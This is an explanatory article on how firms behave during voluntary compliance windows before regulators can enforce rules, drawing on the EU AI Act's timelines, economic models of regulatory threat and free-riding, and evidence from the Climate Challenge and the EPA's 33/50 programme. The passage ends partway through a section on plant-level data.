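# What firms do during voluntary compliance windows before regulators can enforce

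## What is a voluntary compliance window?

A voluntary compliance window is a period in which governments or the public expect firms to follow rules that no regulator can yet enforce. The rules may be ones that firms have promised to follow or ones that a parliament has already passed, but a firm that ignores them during the window risks no fine or order to change course. The window closes on the enforcement date, when a regulator gains the power to investigate and penalise firms. Some windows stay open indefinitely because the expected law is never passed.

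Voluntary compliance windows are common in environmental policy. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) cites counts of more than 300 voluntary agreements in the European Union and around 200 in the United States. Privacy and online safety have also had such windows, as has artificial intelligence since 2023. A government that accepts a pledge, or gives an industry time to prepare, is betting that firms will change their conduct before anyone can compel them to.

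### Four kinds of window

A window has the weakest basis when no law exists yet and an industry pledges to act in the hope of avoiding one that the government has threatened. Such a window has no enforcement date, and will never have one if the pledge succeeds in preventing the law. In 1995 Germany's major industry associations agreed to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20 percent below 1990 levels by 2005, and the government signalled in return that it would not impose an energy tax. American electric utilities had a similar aim when they joined the Climate Challenge programme, a set of greenhouse gas pledges to the US Department of Energy.

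Other windows run while an industry writes a code that a regulator will later register and enforce. In April 2022, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked industry bodies to draft codes on illegal material such as child sexual abuse content. eSafety registered the first five codes on 16 June 2023, and they took effect that December, according to its *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety*. eSafety says breaches now carry fines of up to A$49.5 million.

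A legislature can also pass a law whose duties begin later. The European Commission calls the time in between a transitional period. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its main duties for high-risk AI systems in listed uses, such as recruitment, apply only from 2 December 2027, under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. The European Commission's *Recital 178* encourages providers to comply "on a voluntary basis" until then. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also gave firms a transitional period.

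In the last kind of window, the duty already binds the firm, but the regulator cannot yet enforce it. The AI Act created such a window for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which developers can build into many products. Their providers' duties applied from 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

Compliance that year was voluntary only in effect. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that providers of the most advanced models "must comply" during it. A provider that ignored its duties in January 2026, for example, was breaking the law, even though nobody could yet fine it. Before the enforcement date, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these providers, could talk to them and receive information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI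 Office Actually Have?* describes the change as one from informal engagement to compulsion. The office can now demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and order a model off the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of global annual turnover.

The code of practice that accompanied these duties causes much of the confusion. Signing the code was optional, and a signatory may withdraw at any time, but the law still applied to providers that did not sign. The European Commission told those providers that they would have to demonstrate compliance by other means and report their measures to the AI Office, for instance with an analysis of the gaps between their own practice and the code. They could also expect more requests for information.

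### Co-regulation, threats and free-riding

Australia's codes are an example of co-regulation, in which industry writes or carries out rules and a public authority approves, oversees or backs them. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Regulatory forms* places co-regulation on a scale of government involvement. Self-regulation, where industry writes the rules and is solely responsible for enforcing them, involves government least. In quasi-regulation, government pressures businesses without making the rules part of formal regulation. Co-regulation adds legislative backing, and at the far end of the scale government regulates directly.

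The line between self-regulation and quasi-regulation is blurry. The ALRC uses Australia's advertising code as an example of self-regulation, but acknowledges that it could equally be called quasi-regulation, since governments might have stepped in without the code and still might. That possibility is a regulatory threat, meaning the chance, as firms see it, that binding rules will follow if voluntary action fails. This threat seems to matter a good deal. In a review of voluntary environmental programmes, Coglianese concludes that the most effective ones depend on community pressure and background regulatory threats, and that the effects that studies do detect are generally small.

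A threat of this sort usually applies to a whole industry, so if voluntary action persuades a government to hold off, every firm benefits, including those that did nothing. This creates a problem of free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without bearing one's share of the cost.

Firms can free-ride on a voluntary agreement by staying out of it, or by signing and then carrying on as before. Delmas and Montes-Sancho call the second symbolic cooperation, and contrast it with substantive cooperation, where a firm signs and then improves on the matter the agreement covers. They reserve the term free-riding for firms that refuse to join, but in the wider sense a symbolic signatory is free-riding too, and is harder to spot.

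They classify a signatory as cooperating symbolically if it does not improve significantly more than firms that never signed. So a company can cut its pollution, report the cut truthfully, and still count as a symbolic participant if competitors that did not sign cut theirs by as much.

### How to tell whether a window changed conduct

Additionality is the part of an improvement that would not have happened without the agreement. Researchers have to estimate it because they cannot observe what the same firms would have done over the same years without the agreement. Simpler methods tend to produce estimates more favorable to the agreement.

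The simplest method compares conduct before and after, so the result depends heavily on which year counts as "before". Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* describes the ARET Challenge, a 1994 Canadian scheme that let each facility pick any base year after 1987. Participants could choose a year when their pollution was unusually high. By the end of 1998 they had reported a 67 percent fall in pollution, about half of which happened before the scheme began.

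A better method compares signatories with firms that did not sign. Suppose signatories cut their pollution by 10 percent over the life of an agreement and other firms cut theirs by 6 percent. A before-and-after comparison attributes all 10 points to the agreement. Comparing the two groups attributes only 4 points to it, because whatever led the other firms to cut pollution, such as cheaper equipment or a new pollution law, probably affected the signatories too.

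Now suppose that older records show the signatories already improving 3 points faster than the rest, over a period of the same length, before anyone signed. This is a selection effect, a difference between signatories and others that existed beforehand. Take it away and about 1 point remains:

10 − 6 − 3 = 1

The agreement explains at most about that much, if the old gap would have continued. Any other pressure that fell harder on signatories during those years would also explain part of the last point. The estimate would be too low if the signatories' lead was about to end anyway, or if the agreement also prompted firms that never signed to act, perhaps because they took it as a warning of future regulation.

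The apparent effects of real programmes shrink in much the same way. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Its targets, measured against 1988 levels, were a 33 percent reduction by the end of 1992 and a 50 percent reduction three years later. To join this 33/50 programme, a firm only had to write to the agency pledging some reduction. Releases had fallen by 55 percent by 1995, and many people, including the EPA, cited the programme as a success, but Harrison examined the figure critically.

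| Reductions included | Against 1988 levels | Against 1990 levels |
|---|---|---|
| All reductions by 1995 | 55% | – |
| Those after the programme began | 40% | 47% |
| Those by participants only | 27% | 32% |
| Participants' excess over non-participants | 9% | 11% |

Between 1990 and 1995, participants cut their releases by 55 percent (the same as the headline figure, by coincidence) and non-participants cut theirs by 36 percent. Participants produced only part of the total, so the 19-point difference equals about 11 percent of all releases in 1990.

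Even 11 percent is an upper limit, because the largest polluters were the most likely to join and were also under the most public pressure to clean up, with or without a programme. Two of the 17 chemicals accounted for 27 percent of the reductions after 1990, and both fell under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer. *Toxic Substances* (1994), an earlier report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had raised similar doubts using data up to 1992. It also found substantial falls in chemicals that the programme did not target, which suggests that something else caused much of the decline.

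Researchers can try to correct for selection statistically, as Delmas and Montes-Sancho did for 132 electric utilities. They first estimated how likely each utility was to join from characteristics such as its size, its past spending on pollution control and the political pressure in its home state. They then tested whether this predicted likelihood, rather than whether the utility actually joined, was associated with lower emissions after controlling for other influences such as the fuel it burned. The quality of the correction depends on the data on why firms join.

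Careful studies disagree about whether joining the 33/50 programme led facilities to cut their releases faster. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) re-examined the programme using the releases that facilities must report by law, and found no link between joining and the decline. Madhu Khanna, who also studied individual facilities, found that participants cut their releases faster, though the effect weakened in part of the analysis. The programme's effect was probably small enough that detecting it depends on the method used.

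Sometimes there is no comparison group. Coglianese reports in *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* that the EPA never collected data on trends among firms outside Performance Track, another of its voluntary schemes, so it could never show that the scheme had caused any improvement. Laws with a delayed start pose a similar problem because they cover everyone in the industry. Comparing signatories of the EU's AI code with non-signatories can at best show what signing added, not what the AI Act did, since the Act bound both groups.

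### Self-reports, audits and silence

All of these methods need trustworthy data, and in a voluntary scheme the data often come from the firms themselves. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) compared the reductions that companies reported to a voluntary US greenhouse gas registry with independent figures for their actual emissions. As a group, the participants reported reductions while their emissions rose. Firms that did not take part lowered theirs. The participants could have done this without lying, because the registry let them choose what to report.

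An outside audit guards against this, but many agreements make one impossible. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report their monitoring results and 47 did not require any monitoring. Reported progress also depends on the measure used. Facilities in Canada's pollution inventory reduced their on-site releases by 30 percent by weight between 1993 and 1998, but when Harrison and a colleague adjusted the releases for toxicity, they found a 9 percent increase.

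Public evidence also misses compliance that firms don't disclose, which matters particularly for AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on safety and security promises that the first of them made in July 2023, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. A score of zero could therefore mean that a company had done nothing or that it had done the work without disclosing it.

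Eleven of the 16 firms scored zero on the promise to protect model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a stolen model. Some may well have had good defences and sensibly preferred not to describe them. Others, as Wang and colleagues note, largely did not develop models and had few weights to protect. Readers cannot distinguish these cases from neglect using the published record.

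A published policy also can't show that a company changed course because of a promise, since it might have written the same policy anyway. Asking the company is of limited use because, as Harrison points out, firms that volunteer to forestall regulation have an interest in convincing regulators that they would keep behaving well without it. Sixteen companies are also too few for the kind of statistical correction that researchers could apply to 132 utilities. The AI Office may know more because providers gave it information in compliance dialogues, but outsiders can judge only what the companies or the office choose to release.

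## Why would a firm comply before anyone can punish it?

A firm that complies during a voluntary window spends money now to avoid rules that may never arrive, or that will arrive later regardless. Some measures firms take in these periods pay for themselves, for instance by saving energy, and firms would probably take them without a window. Economists have mostly tried to explain the other measures, usually starting from the threat of regulation.

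### Accepting a target to avoid a law

In the standard model, from Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), a regulator and a firm negotiate a voluntary target for cutting pollution. If they fail to agree, a legislature may impose a target by law, with a fixed probability. The firm accepts a voluntary target if meeting it costs no more than the expected cost of regulation, which is the probability of the law multiplied by the cost of complying with it.

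Suppose that costs are quadratic, so that doubling a cut in pollution quadruples its cost. This is a simple way to represent the fact that firms make the cheapest cuts first. Suppose also that the law has a 25 percent chance of passing, and that any given cut costs 1.44 times as much under the law, perhaps because the firm can no longer choose its own method. If V is the voluntary target and L the legal one, the firm accepts as long as

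V² ≤ 0.25 × 1.44 × L²

The square root of 0.25 × 1.44 is 0.6, so the firm accepts at most 60 percent of the legal target. A one-in-four threat can produce cuts this large because the first 60 percent of the cuts cost only 36 percent as much as all of them. Without the cost advantage, the firm would accept at most 50 percent. If the chance of a law rose to about 70 percent, the firm would accept the whole legal target. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, similarly concluded that a greater threat generally leads to larger cuts, and that a large enough threat can produce the best level for society but won't necessarily do so.

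The 60 percent is a ceiling, and the regulator might settle for much less. Suppose the regulator values every unit of pollution cut equally, and the law would set its target where the benefits exceed the costs by the most. With the numbers above, a voluntary target of about 13 percent of the legal one would then be as good for the regulator as a one-in-four chance of the law. The two sides could therefore agree on anything between 13 and 60 percent, depending on who bargains better. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) shows that such a range always exists in its version of the model, partly because a deal saves the regulator the effort of getting a law passed.

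Fleckinger and Glachant also drop the assumption that the probability of a law is fixed. In their model, the regulator decides how hard to push for one, and has less reason to push if the firm has already made some cuts on its own. A firm can therefore act early to weaken the threat, then negotiate an easier agreement. They find that this early action leaves society worse off if a voluntary agreement follows, but better off if the regulator can only legislate.

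The example so far assumes that the firm meets any target it accepts. Few voluntary agreements are legally binding, however, and Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, considers a firm that can sign and then decide whether to comply. The regulator can punish the firm only by seeking the law, which takes time. The firm therefore compares the cost of complying today with the discounted cost of a future law, including what it would spend on lobbying against it. If the law would take five years to arrive and the firm discounts future costs at 10 percent a year, the 60 percent ceiling in the example falls to about 47 percent, ignoring lobbying. The firm might still agree to a higher target that it doesn't intend to meet, in order to postpone the law. Glachant calls this a "delaying" strategy, and it would be one source of the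 symbolic cooperation that Delmas and Montes-Sancho describe.

### Why a shared threat may not move any single firm

The model above has one firm, or one representative who can negotiate for the whole industry. It leaves out the free-riding that can arise when each firm decides for itself.

In a hypothetical industry of ten firms, complying costs a firm 10, and regulation would cost each firm 40. Regulation is certain if nobody complies, and each firm that complies lowers its probability by 10 percentage points. If all ten comply, the threat disappears and each firm has spent 10 instead of 40. But a single firm that complies spends 10 to reduce its own expected cost from regulation by only 4 (10 percent of 40).

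| Other firms that comply | Firm's expected cost if it complies | Firm's expected cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 40 |
| 5 | 26 | 20 |
| 9 | 10 | 4 |

Complying costs a firm 10 and saves each of the ten firms, itself included, 4. The firm is therefore 6 worse off for complying, whatever the others do. If every firm reasons this way, nobody complies and each pays 40, even though each firm's compliance would have saved the industry 40 in total.

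A stronger threat doesn't necessarily help. A firm would act alone only if regulation would cost it more than 100, so the threat of a moderate cost to every firm might persuade none of them, while a single large company with much more to lose might comply. An industry association could also solve the problem if it could make its members pay their share. Many models, including Glachant's, assume that firms have already found a way to solve it.

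### Why some firms comply while others free-ride

The incentives are different if a government sets a target for the whole industry and will certainly act if the industry misses it. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003; final version 2008) studies this case. It starts with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution and earn $100. A regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16 and will impose a tax of $4 per unit if they don't.

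Under the tax, each firm would cut its emissions to 8 units and earn $64. If the firms share the cut voluntarily, they reach the same emissions but pay no tax, so each earns $96. If one firm makes the entire cut by itself, it earns $84 and the other still earns $100. The table lists Firm 1's profit first, then Firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 takes part | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 takes part | $96, $96 | $84, $100 |
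| Firm 1 stays out | $100, $84 | $64, $64 |

If Firm 2 takes part, Firm 1 does better by staying out. If Firm 2 stays out, Firm 1 does better by taking part, because it earns $84 instead of the $64 it would earn under the tax. In the stable outcome, one firm takes part and the other free-rides, but the model doesn't predict which firm will do which.

The same arithmetic applies to ten such firms with a target of 80 units, which requires a total cut of 20. The tax would again leave each firm $36 worse off than it is today. If four firms take part, each cuts 5 units at a cost of $25, so they prefer this to the tax. If one left, the other three would each have to cut almost 7 units at a cost of about $44, so they would give up and the tax would follow. Each of the four therefore has a reason to stay. The other six have no reason to join, since the four meet the target without them.

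Dawson and Segerson prove the general result that when an industry meets the target voluntarily, only the smallest group of firms for which this is worthwhile will take part. In their model, the industry still meets the target despite free-riding, but at a higher cost. In the ten-firm case, the four participants spend $100 on cutting pollution, while ten firms sharing the cuts equally under the tax would spend $40. The industry still prefers the voluntary route because it avoids the tax payments.

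A harsher threat can therefore increase free-riding. If the tax would cost each firm $45 instead of $36, three firms would be willing to do the work of four. At the other extreme, if the threat were a regulation that required each firm to make an equal cut and imposed no other cost, the industry would meet the target only if every firm took part, and firms would gain nothing by volunteering.

This account is more hopeful than the earlier ten-firm game, but it depends on firms knowing how much they must do to avoid the tax. Each participant stays because the tax would follow if it left. If a government says only that it expects industry to do better, no firm can be confident that its contribution is decisive, and the earlier game is probably the better guide. Even with a clear target, an outcome in which no firm takes part can be stable, because no firm wants to start alone. Dawson and Segerson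 suggest that firms might avoid this outcome because voluntary participation would leave none of them worse off, but the firms would still need to coordinate.

### Doing just enough to prevent a campaign

Legislatures often act because somebody campaigns for a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; journal version 2000) includes those campaigners in its model. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to spend time and money organising and lobbying for stricter rules. If firms have already done enough, the extra improvement consumers could win is not worth that effort and expense.

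Firms therefore aim to do just enough to keep consumers from organising. If organising is very expensive, firms need not do anything. As it becomes cheaper, they have to do more, and eventually they may prefer to do nothing and fight the campaign. Free-riding reduces the cases in which firms can prevent a campaign, because each would like the others to make the cuts. They can still prevent one if the required cuts are small enough and every firm's share is needed to reach them, as in Dawson and Segerson's model. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should let firms coordinate on voluntary cuts.

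They also argue that consumers can benefit from voluntary cuts, under certain assumptions about how lobbying works. Consumers could still have campaigned for stricter rules, and the cuts would have improved the outcome of that campaign, so if they accepted the cuts instead, they must be better off. But this argument depends on the cuts being irreversible, for example because firms have built them into their equipment. If a firm can withdraw a pledge once campaigners have moved on, consumers may end up with neither the voluntary improvement nor the law.

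Maxwell and colleagues tested the link between threats and pollution using the 17 chemicals that the EPA later chose for its 33/50 programme. Releases of these chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped by the main polluting industries, after adjusting for differences such as income and population. The estimate also allowed for the possibility that pollution affects where environmentalists live.

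This supports the idea that firms respond to organised pressure, but it doesn't show whether they feared a law or had other reasons to please environmentally minded neighbours. The national decline is weaker evidence because two of the chemicals that Maxwell and colleagues treat as unregulated fell under the Montreal Protocol.

Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars, including Coglianese, who think voluntary approaches work best when backed by a strong threat. However, Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, show that a higher chance of regulation can lead firms to do less. In their model, an industry can prevent a campaign by making a large enough cut, but the required cut grows as a proposed law becomes more likely to pass.

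The table below applies their model to a campaign that costs a tenth of what the campaigners would gain from the full legal target. Costs are quadratic, and meeting the legal target would cost the industry 100.

| Chance that a proposed law passes | Cut needed to prevent a campaign, as a share of the legal target | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of doing nothing | Does the industry act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
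| 15% | 33% | 11 | 15 | Yes |
| 50% | 80% | 64 | 50 | No |
| 90% | 89% | 79 | 90 | Yes |

When a law requiring cuts is unlikely to pass, an industry can discourage campaigners with a small voluntary cut. When the law has a 50 percent chance of passing, campaigners are much harder to discourage, and the industry would rather risk the law. At 90 percent, the industry expects to make the cuts anyway, so it is willing to make slightly smaller ones voluntarily. An industry that does nothing may therefore face a stronger threat of legislation than one that makes a small cut.

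### When the enforcement date is fixed

Once a legislature has passed a law and set an enforcement date, firms can no longer prevent the rules by behaving well. They will have to pay for compliance eventually and can choose only when to start.

Suppose compliance has a set-up cost of 10 million and running costs of 2 million a year, and the firm's capital costs it 10 percent a year. By waiting one year, the firm saves a year's cost of capital on the set-up and a year of running costs:

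(10 million × 10%) + 2 million = 3 million

A provider of general-purpose AI models with these costs would have saved about 3 million by ignoring its duties until the EU's one-year window ended.

Waiting is worth even more if the legislature might drop the rules before the enforcement date. A 20 percent chance of never having to pay the 10 million adds 2 million to the expected saving, for a total of 5 million.

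A firm complies early only if it gains more than it would save by waiting. One possible gain is leniency from the regulator. The EPA promised that joining the 33/50 programme would not affect how it enforced other rules, but Innes and Sam (2008) found that participants did receive lighter scrutiny, and that firms seem to have expected this. The agency's later Performance Track scheme openly offered members rewards, including less frequent reporting and more flexible air permits.

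Concern for its reputation could also lead a firm to comply early if customers or investors care about compliance and can tell which firms have complied. Learning is a more ambiguous reason, because an early start gives a firm time to find cheaper methods, but other firms may be able to copy them. Brau and Carraro (2011) note in *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* that agreements can spread low-cost ways of cutting emissions, and that some of the benefits reach firms that did not sign. A firm that expects this has a reason to let its competitors go first.

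The last reason is to avoid a rush. Set-up work takes time, and specialists may be scarce and expensive just before the deadline. If waiting creates a 10 percent chance of missing the date, and missing it would cost the firm 30 million in penalties and lost sales, the expected loss is 3 million, which cancels the saving in the first example. But a firm doesn't need to start a full year early to avoid this risk. If the work takes four months, the firm might start six months ahead and still keep half the saving.

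### Predictions to test

If firms act mainly to prevent a law, their voluntary targets should usually be weaker than what the law would have required. The targets can be as strict as the law when regulation is very likely, or when the voluntary route is much cheaper. A firm that goes well beyond the expected law probably has another motive, such as selling to customers who will pay for it. The regulator may have bargained badly, so a weak target doesn't prove that the threat of a law was weak.

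Industry-wide agreements should have free riders, but whether the industry meets its overall target is better evidence of which model is right. If Dawson and Segerson are right, a core of firms should do enough to meet the target despite the free riders, and should stop if one of them leaves. If the first ten-firm game is closer to reality, the industry should miss its target, and most of any improvement should come from work that firms would have done anyway.

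When the enforcement date is fixed, firms are likely to concentrate their compliance work in the months before it. Those that start earlier are likely to need more time to set up, or to have more to gain from regulators and customers. Steady progress regardless of the date would suggest that something other than enforcement was motivating firms. A burst of work soon after the date would suggest that they had not expected the regulator to act immediately.

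## Do early signatories to environmental agreements change what they do?

Much of the evidence on early signatories comes from two American programmes of the 1990s, the Climate Challenge for electric utilities and the EPA's 33/50 programme on toxic releases. In both, researchers found that firms that joined at the start did better than firms that stayed out, but later joiners did not. It is much less clear whether joining early caused the difference, and some of the estimates are too large to take literally.

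### A programme to forestall climate rules

After the Clinton administration failed to get an energy tax through Congress in 1993, it turned to a plan that relied on voluntary action to return US greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. It also looked into tradable emission credits. New rules would have fallen heavily on electric utilities, which produced about 40 percent of the country's CO2. Their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, helped create the Climate Challenge to show that the industry could cut emissions without regulation.

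The Department of Energy encouraged this hope by telling utilities on the programme's website that "an effective voluntary effort may negate the need for legislation or regulation", and that early cuts might earn them credit under a later law. But the threat behind the programme was fairly weak. Heo, Krutilla and Good (2009), in *Can Voluntary Environmental Program Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?*, judge that binding limits were unlikely in the near term once the tax had failed.

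Each utility chose its own commitment from six types. It could promise to reduce its emissions to 1990 levels or below, to emit less per unit of electricity, to finance particular projects, or to contribute to an industry initiative. A utility could therefore keep its promise without lowering its own emissions. The department reviewed participants' annual progress reports but had no penalties for those that fell short, and a utility could leave at any time. Weak goals may be a common problem in voluntary programmes. EPOnline's *Study* (2008) describes a review by Darnall and Sides of nine earlier studies of such programmes. The review found disappointing results, which Darnall attributed partly to undemanding targets.

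After more than a year of negotiations over the rules, the department held a signing ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995. Delmas and Montes-Sancho count the utilities that signed there, which had helped to design the programme, as early joiners. Late joiners signed between the end of 1995 and the end of 1998, when the programme was running and well publicised.

### Emissions of early and late joiners

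Of the 132 utilities in Delmas and Montes-Sancho's sample, 62 joined early, 21 joined late and 49 never joined. All were large investor-owned companies, and together they emitted about three quarters of the electricity sector's CO2.

The comparison between the groups corrects for selection in two stages. The first estimates each utility's chances of joining early, joining late or staying out. For example, a large utility in a state with strong environmental politics might have a 70 percent chance of joining early, a 10 percent chance of joining late and a 20 percent chance of staying out. The second stage uses these chances to explain how much CO2 the utility emitted per megawatt-hour of electricity between 1996 and 2000, after allowing for its reliance on fossil fuels, the age of its plants and any mergers.

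| Group | Utilities | Estimated difference from non-participants (tons of CO2 per megawatt-hour) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 83 | −0.055 | 0.152 |
| Early joiners | 62 | −0.486 | 0.180 |
| Late joiners | 21 | +0.194 | 0.223 |

Each estimate compares a utility certain to belong to the group with one certain to stay out. An estimate more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance, so only early joiners clearly differ from non-participants. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put the relative reduction at 14.1 percent for early joiners and 1.6 percent for all participants. They conclude that early joiners cooperated substantively and late joiners only symbolically.

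The percentages match the result of dividing the estimates by 0.69 tons, the US average in 1996, and spreading the result evenly over five years. If they were calculated this way, they imply that early joiners cut their emissions per megawatt-hour by about 70 percent in total, which is not believable for companies that made up so much of an industry whose emissions were rising. The study is better evidence that early joiners had lower emission rates than of how much lower they were.

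It is also hard to blame late joiners for the weak overall result, as Delmas and Montes-Sancho do, because they made up only 21 of the 83 participants. If the estimates for the two groups are right, the average across all participants should be about −0.31, not −0.055. The estimates come from different versions of the first stage, so they needn't agree exactly, and −0.31 is just within the overall estimate's margin of error. But with a margin that wide, the study can't rule out a substantial effect for the programme as a whole. The effect on late joiners is even less certain, with a margin of error that runs from a reduction of about 0.24 tons to an increase of about 0.63.

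### Who joined early

Early joiners were prominent companies under political pressure. Other things equal, utilities among the four largest electricity sellers in a state had more than three times the odds of joining early rather than late, and members of the Edison Electric Institute had roughly twice the odds. Early joiners also spent more on regulatory proceedings, and members of Congress from their states voted for environmental measures more often. This fits the idea that the firms with the most to lose from regulation act first.

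Utilities that joined early had also spent more on pollution controls before they signed. They had good reasons to join, since they could put their past efforts on record in case they earned credit later, and could press competitors to spend too. Late joiners had invested less in pollution controls than utilities that never joined.

Staying out could embarrass a company with a poor record. Nine months after the ceremony, the Council on Economic Priorities, a non-profit group, put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Joining late carried little risk. In October 1996 the Department of Energy announced that participants had already promised cuts worth 45 percent of what the United States had pledged at the 1992 world environmental summit. A utility that joined after that could share the credit, and might reasonably have thought nobody would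 notice if it did nothing.

### Did joining early cause the improvement?

Early joiners may have performed better even before the programme began. The second stage of Delmas and Montes-Sancho's analysis models a utility's emissions per megawatt-hour during the programme, not the change since before it, and does not control for the utility's earlier emission rate. If the kinds of utilities that joined early already emitted less for a given fuel mix, that difference could appear in the results as an effect of the programme.

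The two-stage method is supposed to prevent such mistakes, but it works only if some of the characteristics that predict joining have no other influence on emissions. The first stage includes how efficiently a utility produces electricity. Delmas and Montes-Sancho say that efficiency affects environmental performance, yet they leave it out of the second stage. Efficient utilities were more likely to join, so the programme's estimated effect may include some of the benefits of efficiency.

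Early joiners' spending on pollution controls suggests that they were used to spending money on environmental problems, but not necessarily that their CO2 emissions were already falling. Much of the money went on equipment such as scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide and do little about CO2.

Heo and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing each power plant with itself over time. Their data cover 358 plants from 1990 to 2006, including 225 whose owners joined the Climate Challenge. During the programme, the estimated reduction in a plant's CO2 emissions from participation was about 44 pounds per megawatt-hour, or 2 percent of the average, and was not statistically significant. From 2001 to 2006 the reduction was about 67 pounds, or 3 percent, and was statistically significant. Participants had also moved slightly towards fuels that emit less CO2.

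The delayed effect could mean that investments made under the programme took years to reduce emissions. It could also reflect growing public concern about climate change, as Heo and colleagues acknowledge. They do not separate early joiners from late ones, but early joiners made up three quarters of the participants in Delmas and Montes-Sancho's sample. If early joiners had cut their emissions by anything close to 0.486 tons (roughly 1,000 pounds), the average effect across participating plants should have been far larger than 44 pounds.

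Federal limits on nitrogen oxides seem to have reduced CO2 emissions more than the Climate Challenge did. Plants that had to meet the limits lowered their CO2 emissions by about 80 pounds per megawatt-hour, perhaps because some switched from coal to gas. These plants were also more likely to belong to utilities in the Climate Challenge, so a study that ignored the limits could easily attribute their effect to the programme.

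The earliest evaluation, *Voluntary behavior by electric utilities* (Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider, 2000), examined large utilities east of the Rocky Mountains from 1995 to 1997 and found that participants did not reduce their emissions significantly more than non-participants. Heo and colleagues report that the sample was 41 utilities, and that those pledging larger cuts increased their emissions more than non-participants did. This is a reason to distrust large pledges, but the sample is small and two years is a short time to change how a utility generates power. The data also end too early to show what the early joiners had achieved by 2000.

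The industry missed the 1990 target by a wide margin. Power companies in a federal reporting programme claimed more than a billion tons of pollution cuts between 1990 and 2000, while the sector's emissions grew by 25 percent, according to NRDC's *Voluntary Global Warming Pollution Schemes a Failure* (2001). NRDC is an environmental group that was campaigning for binding limits. Its comparison doesn't prove that the programme had no effect, because demand for electricity was also growing. Dawson and Segerson's model predicts that a core of committed firms will meet the target on everyone's behalf when a tax is certain to follow failure. There was clearly no such core among the utilities, but they weren't certain to face a tax if they failed.

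### The dispute over the 33/50 programme

The 33/50 programme is easier to study because it had thousands of potential participants and the law required facilities to report their toxic releases whether or not they joined. Like the Climate Challenge, it had no penalties for dropping out or missing the target. The EPA offered participants publicity and certificates. About 17 percent of eligible companies joined, and they accounted for about 60 percent of the releases in 1988.

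The economists Madhu Khanna and Neha Khanna disagree about whether the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program worked. In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Madhu Khanna and Damon (1999) studied chemical companies and found that, after correcting for the kinds of companies that chose to join, participation led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. It also reduced companies' current return on investment but improved their expected long-run profits. The drop in current returns suggests that participants spent money on cleaner production rather than only signing a letter.

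In *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) studied 19 groups of manufacturing industries over a longer period, from 1991 to 1995. They concluded that releases fell because of an independent trend, not because of the programme. The programme's apparent effect vanished once they accounted for the reductions companies had made before 1991 and for changes over time that affected all companies.

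Bad publicity and the prospect of regulation both give good reason to expect such a trend. The government began publishing figures on companies' toxic releases in 1989, and bad publicity could prompt quick promises. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes companies that approached the EPA and pledged to improve as soon as they featured prominently in an advertisement about polluters. In 1990, Congress listed all 17 of the programme's chemicals as hazardous air pollutants, so companies knew that mandatory standards were coming. A company might have cut its releases early to prepare for those standards and joined the programme to get credit for it.

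Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, left out the two chemicals that companies had to phase out under the Montreal Protocol, so that those required cuts would not be credited to the voluntary programme. For the other 15 chemicals, participation reduced releases in some industries and to some parts of the environment, such as air or water, but not in others. Gamper-Rabindran also suggested that companies may have lowered their reported releases by sending more waste for recycling, which the programme did not count, instead of producing less waste.

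Other researchers still found an effect after allowing for some of these objections. Innes and Sam, who covered a broad range of manufacturers and controlled for changes over time, found that participants cut their releases significantly during the programme and in the three years after it. No single control has settled the argument, partly because the studies cover different industries and years.

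### Plants instead of companies

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers defined participation. The EPA counted a company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part, and most studies did the same. Bi and Khanna (2008) obtained records for individual plants for their conference draft, *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*. The participating companies owned more than 5,800 plants, but only 1,033 of these had made a commitment, so the earlier studies that counted by company included more than five times as many plants as had committed.

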